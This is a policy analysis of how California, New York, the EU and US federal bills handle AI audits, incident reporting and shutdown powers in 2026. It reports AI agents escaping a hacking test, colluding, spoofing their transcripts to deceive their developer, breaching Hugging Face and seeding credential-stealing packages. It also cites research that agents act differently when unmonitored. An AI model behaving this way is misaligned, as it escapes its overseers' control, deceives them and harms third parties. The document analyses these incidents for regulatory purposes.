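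Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* would find it harder to ignore replication, because they must assess loss of control and the code lists replication as a possible cause. But the code lets each company choose the scenarios and sets no replication score at which the company would have to stop.

### Auditors and verifiers

Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers starting in 2028. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the governor's request, mentions that legislators in Illinois and New York were then discussing bills with annual audits. New York's final law does not require them. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

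An audit's value depends on what the auditor compares the developer's conduct with. If the auditor checks that conduct only against the developer's own plan, a clean audit shows that the developer followed the plan, but not that the plan was adequate.

Random Lengths News reports that California passed two laws on AI auditors and verifiers in 2026. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to speed up work on both.

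These laws mainly concern verifiers. As the newspaper describes them, neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. They could still make later audit duties more credible, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has an incentive to pick a lenient one.

The EU code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access, after a model's release, to its most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they usually cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. They need not provide this access for a model that is about as safe as one they have already assessed.

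Experts strongly favour testing by outsiders before release. In the survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% agreed that it would effectively reduce systemic risk, depending on the type of risk, and 98% considered it technically feasible. The survey measured opinions, not the results of audits. An audit before release would also have come too late for the Hugging Face breach, because the agents escaped during a test of a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

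### Should the law set a standard for control?

Critics object that companies write their own safety limits. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the code lets providers choose the measures they consider "appropriate" if they can justify the choice. Its suggested safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and tools to monitor incidents, are optional. It has no specific rules on emergency stops or supervising agents. More than a thousand people and organisations helped draft the code, but critics complained that several large American companies had privileged access near the end.

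The AI Office must judge whether each company's reasons are good enough, and it may not have enough experts to do so. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the office had 125 employees in late 2025, spread over six units with many other tasks. METR, which concentrates on the risks of AI agents, had about 30. The experts who led the code's drafting wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone.

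The paper's broader criticism is that the EU wrote its Act for conventional AI. The EU largely assumed that a provider can describe a system's risks when it goes on the market, and that those risks will stay fairly stable. That assumption works reasonably well for a program that sorts job applications. It works less well for an agent, which may take hundreds of steps in surroundings its developer did not foresee, using tools somebody else added.

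The Act's most specific rule on human control does not cover most agents either. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk AI system and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. But "high-risk" refers to particular uses, such as decisions about education or justice, so an agent in a hacking test falls outside the rule. Even for systems the rule covers, Gardhouse and colleagues find that the provider must design the means of oversight, but the business that runs the system has no clear duty to put them into practice.

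The July breach partly supports the criticism. The agents worked together, which a developer would probably not discover by testing one agent at a time. The code lists collusion between models as a possible source of risk, so a signatory should consider it, but the code sets no minimum precautions for tests with many agents.

Defenders of flexible rules reply that legislators have no agreed technical standard for control to write into law. Bommasani and colleagues refer to a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation", and the code describes the search for effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge". Test results can also mislead. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents may follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they do not.

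A standard that legislators adopt too early could ban the wrong models. If a legislature had prohibited every model that passed the first Fudan replication test in 2024, it would have banned Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which copied themselves in a laboratory where researchers had supplied everything they needed. A more dangerous model might have remained legal because it refused to replicate during the test.

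The defenders' reply is convincing against a numerical limit on the risk of losing control. Aviation regulators can require that an aircraft system fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours, because engineers have good methods and decades of data for estimating failure rates. Nobody can estimate with anything close to that confidence how likely a frontier model is to escape.

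The reply is much weaker as an objection to specific precautions. Legislators do not need a mature science of AI evaluation to require that hacking tests run on networks with no route to the internet, or that staff stop a run after a containment alarm. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let an ExploitGym run continue, and a rule on alarms could have changed that decision. Such a rule would not guarantee control and would sometimes interrupt harmless tests, but it would apply whatever each company had promised.

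On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards for AI developers instead of letting them set their own, Random Lengths News reports. Developers would also need independent testing during training, development and deployment, and verified procedures for containing their models. The legislature would still have to decide what the standards should require.

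## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

When a developer's precautions fail, officials usually find out only if the developer reports it or the victim goes public. California, New York and the EU all require developers to report some incidents, but the laws differ on which ones. For example, if a frontier model copied itself to rented servers without hurting anyone, a developer that had signed the EU's code of practice would have five days to report it to the EU but might not have to report it to California.

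### The three duties

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident", and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, defines it the same way. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident", and the code of practice adds deadlines and detail.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Mostly events that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage | The same | Death or serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental-rights law; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
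| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code |
| Deadline runs from | Discovery of the incident | A finding, or facts supporting a reasonable belief, that it happened | The company's awareness that its model was involved |
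| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Under the code, every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

Governor Hochul proposed that New York adopt California's 15-day deadline and require reports only of incidents that had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislative leaders negotiated the deadline down to 72 hours and added incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred. Under New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the amending bill, the 72 hours can start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". A California developer can argue that it has not discovered an incident until it has finished investigating. New York's reporting rules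 did not apply to the incidents of 2026, because the reporting article in New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The two state laws require a report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Signatories of the EU code must also describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and their response, and later analyse the root cause. California exempts the reports from public records requests. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year.

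### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident. One is unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury". The breach meets neither condition, because OpenAI has reported no theft of weights and nobody was hurt. Even if a foreign government stole the weights of an unreleased frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this heading until somebody was injured.

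SB 53 also makes harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" reportable. The harm presumably has to reach the scale in the law's definition of that risk, and no published account of the breach describes harm near that scale. Stolen code and data would count towards the $1 billion threshold for property damage, because the law includes intangible property.

Loss of control of a frontier model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law does not define loss of control, so lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI lost it, but this breach would not be reportable on this ground either way because it caused no injury.

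The remaining category does not require an injury and fits the breach best. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Some of the agents seem to have deceived OpenAI. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, notes that they got around the measures isolating them from one another and that some spoofed their own transcripts. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply. ExploitGym was an evaluation, but OpenAI designed it to bring out hacking skills, and "this behavior" in the exception most naturally refers to deceiving the developer. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with the filters off invites every kind of rule-breaking,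 but that reading seems weaker.

Whether the incident increased catastrophic risk, as the requirement demands, is harder to settle. A prosecutor could point out that agents reached the internet again a day after the tests resumed, and then attacked another company for days. OpenAI could answer that the damage was limited and that its commercial products have filters the test agents lacked. LawAI thinks no developer can judge this with confidence. It also notes that public data does not confirm whether the research prototype took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and an incident involving only a model below that threshold would not be reportable.

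So the breach may qualify under one of the four categories, and a developer would have a respectable legal argument for not reporting it. If it did qualify, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, when staff linked the company's agents to the attack, the California deadline was 4 August. New York's 72-hour period would have ended on 23 July.

California's legislators chose this high bar. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments in 2025 narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The part of SB 53 on whistleblowers still has a somewhat wider definition, which counts theft of a model's weights if it damages property, even if the model is not a frontier model. But that definition only helps decide which employees the law protects, not what the company must report.

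### Serious incidents in the EU

The duty in Article 55 to report serious incidents depends on a definition from another part of the AI Act. The EU first wrote the law for AI systems and added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. It never adapted the definition. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
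- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

LawAI finds that the Hugging Face breach meets none of these on a literal reading. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the EU's sense. LawAI sees no infringement of fundamental rights serious enough to count, though the text doesn't define how serious an infringement must be. The agents used Hugging Face users' credentials, so a regulator might try an argument based on data protection law. "Property" appears to mean physical objects here, unlike in California, and the agents damaged none.

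The European Commission (2025) tried to close this gap in its guidelines. It considers that the duty also covers "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including self-exfiltration and cyberattacks. It reasons that such breaches may be relevant to two other duties in Article 55, to reduce systemic risk and to keep the model secure.

A company could object that a breach "related to the model" means only an attack on the model, and OpenAI's model was the attacker. LawAI answers that the guidelines cannot be limited to outside attacks, because in self-exfiltration the model is the actor. The code of practice supports LawAI's reading, because it requires a report if the "involvement" of a signatory's model led to a serious breach. Officials are also supposed to learn about systemic risks from these reports, which they could not do if developers left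 out attacks by their own models. EU judges would probably give weight to that purpose.

This argument is strong against OpenAI and Anthropic, which promised to follow the code, but weaker against Meta, which refused to sign. Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court, and a company facing a fine could argue that the Commission has no power to widen a definition that legislators wrote.

The dispute over whether the Act covers models under test also affects reporting. OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model behind some of the agents, on 9 July, after the agents had escaped but before they got into Hugging Face's servers. LawAI argues that once Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, OpenAI's report also had to cover the unreleased prototype. A report that omitted the model behind most of the attack would hardly contain the "relevant information" that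 Article 55 requires.

### Five days for escaped weights

The code's chapter on safety and security, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets a deadline for each kind of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
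| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadlines apply except "in exceptional circumstances". A company must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the event.

Under the code, exfiltration occurs when the model itself or an unauthorised person accesses the weights in secure storage or transfers them out of it. This applies even if the weights never reach another computer and nobody runs them. In the first hypothetical case, in which a frontier model copies itself to rented servers, the developer would therefore have to report the exfiltration even if it stopped the copies from starting.

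SB 53 would treat the same case differently, and the developer would not have to report it to California as a critical safety incident. The model exfiltrated its weights and the developer lost control of it, but neither is reportable without an injury. The false customer details would not make the case reportable either, because they deceived the hosting companies and the law covers only deception of the developer. The developer would have to report the escape if the model had also deceived it while escaping, in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 does require large developers to publish their practices for securing unreleased weights and to follow them.

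In the second hypothetical case, nobody would have to report the altered open-weight model under any of the three laws, because the original developer's model is too small and the person who altered it is unknown. SB 53 lets members of the public report a critical safety incident and encourages frontier developers to report incidents with smaller models. A security researcher who noticed the spreading copies could write to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office would not have to review the message.

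All these deadlines start only once the developer knows something about the incident. OpenAI took twelve days to connect its agents with the attack, and none of those days counted toward a deadline. This is a weakness, because a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that watches its agents closely.

### What the companies told the Commission

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before the public learned of them, officials said on 31 July in a briefing reported by The Indian Express. OpenAI went public on 21 July, one day after it connected the agents with the attack, so it told the Commission well within the code's five days. But a private briefing may not contain everything a first report must, and the officials said they were still waiting for more information.

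In another case, ABC Color reports, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, between 11 May and 2 July. They stored results there, exchanged links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, traced 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents.

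Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report on DseWiki but declined to say when. Officials would have learned little new from a report filed after the researchers published. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the case, because most of the agents did what any visitor to a wiki can do, and vandalising web pages falls well short of serious harm to property. The filing suggests that OpenAI either reads its duty broadly or reported as a precaution.

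In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI found that OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and that OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI may not have reported the RubyGems incident partly because the definition of a serious incident is uncertain. If the packages stole nothing, the incident was a near miss, which the code defines as a case where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories include data on near misses in reports on related serious incidents but do not have to report a near miss by itself.

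### The Commission's information requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles. One set covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring of models on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients. A separate set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. News reports often merge the two sets, but the figure of 30 refers only to the requests about training data summaries.

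Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the requests at a summit in Dublin in October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* presents these requests as a new step that followed a meeting with the Commission's scientific panel on 9 October. But Virkkunen may simply have been identifying two recipients of the August requests, since the subjects she listed closely match theirs and, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, the Commission had until then named no companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' report, says the AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

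On 6 November, the Commission asked both companies specifically about their incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen, who told reporters in Lisbon that officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. She said the companies had filed reports as the Act requires, but that these did not give officials an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

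A request for information can require a provider to hand over documentation and anything else needed to show that it complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider that gives such information, or ignores the request, risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches Article 55. A company could therefore be fined for its answer even if it handled the incident correctly.

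Mondaq describes a request as a tool that comes before formal proceedings. It is not a finding that the company broke the law. Virkkunen said in November that requests always come first and that an investigation was still possible, although some headlines called the October requests an investigation. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself. Testing could reveal more than further questions, because the companies do not always know what their agents have done.

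The Commission might also be able to penalise providers for not reporting incidents that happened before its powers began. Providers have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the guidelines provide for fines from 2 August 2026 against any provider that was not fully compliant on that date. If the RubyGems incident was reportable and still unreported in August 2026, the Commission could argue that the breach was continuing.

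### Proposals to widen reporting

OpenAI proposed a change to SB 53 in August 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, since the agents downloaded private code, but not a model that paid for its servers, because it would not have broken into anybody's systems. The proposal as quoted does not expressly require companies to report the incidents they find.

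In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how California could extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like those that summer, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The recommendations were due on 16 November.

LawAI has responded to the order by proposing amendments that would require developers to report theft of unreleased weights, autonomous cyberattacks and any case in which a model circumvents its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies would need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look for them. The state could compel records and testimony, and confidentially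 warn other developers about weaknesses their models share.

The institute wants the Commission to confirm that attacks by a model count as reportable incidents, and to extend reporting to internal models that cause substantial effects in the EU. It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do. Under the current code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the company can still be fined for whatever went wrong.

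One objection to wide definitions is that agencies would receive so many trivial reports that they would overlook the important ones. Agents often break small rules. The UK AI Security Institute's July figures show 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, or about one for every six. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 agents would have about 1,560 such actions to report. The rate may well be lower in ordinary use, but developers run far more than 10,000 agents.

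The objection is strongest against making every circumvention of a developer's controls reportable, because that would include an agent installing a forbidden software package to finish its task. It is weaker against the other categories in LawAI's proposal. A developer can tell fairly clearly whether weights have left their storage or an agent has entered another company's systems, and the publicly known cases of 2026 would not have swamped an agency. The EU code also lets companies combine similar incidents in one report, so OpenAI would not have needed to file 3,103 reports on DseWiki. Virkkunen complained in November that she had too little information, though the EU's current definition is much narrower than the ones reformers propose.

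## Who can order a model shut down

An order to shut down an AI model can aim to block the release of a new model, end a service by making the developer turn off a model it already runs, or stop copies running on machines the developer does not control. In early December 2026, the EU had a statutory power over releases and services. The United States had stopped a service in June, but only by stretching its export law. No authority in the table had a shutdown power designed for copies outside the developer's control.

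| Authority | Stop a release | Stop a service the developer runs | Stop copies the developer does not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, in the EU, for models the AI Act covers | Yes, in the EU | No, unless somebody else has become the provider |
| US Commerce Department | For foreign nationals only, through a disputed use of export law | The same | No |
| California | No | No | No |
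| United Kingdom | No | No | No |
| China | Yes, for services offered to the public | Yes, for services offered to the public | No specific power |

The table covers only powers over AI models in particular. Courts can also issue injunctions in ordinary lawsuits, and police can seize servers.

### Articles 92 and 93 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself if it can't tell from the provider's documents whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

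Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A restriction limits the model's availability in the EU. Withdrawal ends its supply, and a recall also involves getting it back from existing customers or disabling it for them. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for complete AI systems, so what they require for a model is somewhat unclear.

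Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that ignores one risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches Article 55. Mondaq describes a restriction as a step for serious cases, after requests for information and an evaluation. But Article 93 requires an evaluation first only for measures against systemic risk, so the Commission could arguably go straight to a restriction.

The AI Office can also start a structured dialogue before it requests anything, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. This procedure would suit a dispute over a weak safety framework but would probably be too slow for agents that are already attacking other companies. Neither article sets out an emergency procedure.

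The Commission had apparently used neither article by early December 2026. Its last publicly known step against OpenAI and Anthropic was the set of questions it sent on 6 November. If it ordered a recall, the provider could comply by cutting off European customers while still running the model in an American data centre. Agents running there could still attack computers in Europe.

### How the Commerce Department stopped two Anthropic models

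On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation with AI companies on the release of frontier models. Within two weeks, the government was in dispute with Anthropic over its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary about this, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then refused a request from senior officials to withdraw the models voluntarily. The Miami Herald reports that David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said officials had asked the company to fix or pull the model and had issued an order only "reluctantly".

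The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

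In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. As the company understood it, the bypass was a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other companies' models could also do. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with such a narrow weakness would stop all new releases in the industry. The company had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell which side had judged the risk better.

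On 26 June Commerce exempted a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said these partners operated and defended critical infrastructure. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and report security risks, work with the government on releasing current and future models, and disclose malicious use. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

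The government can also delay a release by asking. On the day of the partial exemption, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would give its next models first to a small group of partners. The developer could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that did.

### Why export law is a poor fit

Export controls depend on who receives a technology and where, but a safety order should depend on what the technology could do, whoever is using it. Anthropic shut down both models worldwide because it could not check users' nationality. If it had been able to, it could have kept them running for American citizens, including any who wanted to exploit the bypass. A licence requirement also would not stop an American company from running a dangerous test with American staff.

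The legal basis was also doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm finds some factual basis for that concern, because the models could reportedly find and exploit unknown software flaws, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person worldwide.

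Anthropic's customers sent requests to the models over the internet and never received the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export when no code or technology was transferred. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have it.

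No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

Commerce's action is partly defensible. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the department fairly regularly sends private letters of this kind to stop chip exports to China. Without broader safety rules, it may have no other tool. This helps explain why officials turned to export law in June, but it also suggests that they need a different power for the next case.

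### California has no shutdown power yet

California cannot order a developer to shut down a model, but its attorney general can seek civil penalties from large developers that breach SB 53.

In 2024 California came close to adopting a related duty. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. The duty would have covered training runs and models under the developer's control, so it left out copies that other people had downloaded. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

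Critics feared that SB 1047 would stifle innovation and crush open-source AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. But after the incidents of summer 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require a kill switch.

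### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies to maintain the means of shutting down their systems and to carry out emergency orders from the Department of Homeland Security, according to Anadolu Agency. It would not give officials a way to shut systems down themselves. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the bill, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems.

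The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. The company that runs the system and offers it to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

The cost threshold can be converted into FLOP. At $4 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys 25 million GPU-hours. If each GPU runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the total is:

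25 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the threshold would be about 7 × 10²⁵. Both figures lie between the EU's 10²⁵ and California's 10²⁶. The threshold would rise whenever cloud prices fell, because the same money would buy more computation, so a model could drop out of coverage without changing.

Read literally, the revenue test would have kept the bill from covering OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, even if the bill had already been law. OpenAI released that model in 2026, so it cannot have earned $500 million from selling it in 2025. Homeland Security could avoid this by treating successive models as one system, or by changing the definitions, which it would have to update by rule every year.

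The department could issue an order after any of four "covered incidents":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system concealing its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

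A loss-of-control scenario includes a system changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Self-exfiltration would therefore justify an order even if nobody was hurt, whereas it would trigger the duty to report under SB 53 only if someone was. But the definition could also cover an agent that ignores a minor instruction to finish its task. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

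Under the bill, Homeland Security could start with a less drastic order than a shutdown, such as slowing a system down, limiting its users or computing power, disabling one capability, or moving services to a backup or an earlier version. After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance through audits, inspections or other technical checks.

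A company could ask the secretary of homeland security to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order within 60 days of its issue. The maximum penalty would be $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations.

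None of the triggers applies to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) or "other structured testing". Without this exclusion, a developer could face a shutdown order for discovering in testing that its model resists being turned off. But the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began in a test, and Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would cover it. Homeland Security could argue that the breach wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. OpenAI could respond that the agents were still part of "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The bill would be clearer if the exclusion ended as soon as a system left its test environment.

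The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support for kill switches in both parties, but describes the timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

### The bill Anthropic backs

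Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written mainly for the federal government, on 10 June, two days before it received the Commerce letter. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026), the company proposed legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

Anthropic has since lobbied for a bill based on the framework. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which relies on reporting by Politico, describes a procedure in three stages:

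1. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department periodically assesses the company and its models. The company may pay the evaluator, provided this does not affect its independence.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, it reports this to Commerce within 72 hours. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the company losing control of a model.
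3. Commerce takes the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., who decides whether to halt the release.

No other federal department or official could order a company to stop releasing a model. If this provision also covered state officials, it would block the power California is considering. Under the bill, a judge would have had to agree before Anthropic lost its two models in June, unless Commerce could still use export law separately. Evidence of a narrow bypass would have had little chance of meeting the bill's threshold.

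The bill's main power is to stop a release, according to Tom's Hardware. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on another federal bill, but disagreements with Anthropic delayed it, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, citing Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving Commerce an "ongoing injunction power". That power would presumably let the department obtain further restrictions after a model went on sale. As of early December, no member of Congress appears to have introduced the bill Anthropic backs.

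### California's November report

California's Government Operations Agency finished its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later. Under the shutdown proposal, state officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu. CalMatters reports a further condition, that companies have refused to contain the system themselves.

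The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened and update its guidance. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate in advance that they could shut down their models.

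The report is a recommendation and gives nobody a new power. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with it to put "real shutdown authority into law". The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not clearly prevent such a law, because shutdown orders are not among the subjects on which it would override state law.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Bill Anthropic backs | California's report |
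|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | State officials |
| When they can act | After a covered incident | When a catastrophe is imminent | When a catastrophe is imminent, or there is a serious risk of loss of control |
| Role of the courts | Review afterwards | Decision beforehand | Review afterwards, with a possible temporary injunction |
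| Deadline for reporting to officials | 15 days | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| Status in early December 2026 | Bill in a House committee | Apparently not introduced | Recommendation |

The reporting deadline matters because officials cannot stop a system they don't know about. The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an escape to Homeland Security, so a company could comply and still report it long after an emergency order would have been useful.

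### Could a government abuse the power?

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes or favour a competitor. The June episode makes this a serious objection. President Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March the company sued the Pentagon for labelling it a national security threat. Just Security notes speculation that the government singled Anthropic out. Sacks's account suggests a real disagreement over a security flaw, and nobody has published proof of another motive. But companies and the public could not check the government's motive, because the order and the reasons for it were secret. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile".

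The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on this in some respects. It has written triggers, and the secretary would have to report and explain every order to Congress. However, the first appeal goes to the secretary who issued the order, and the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. A company could lose its main product for months because of an order that a court later found unlawful.

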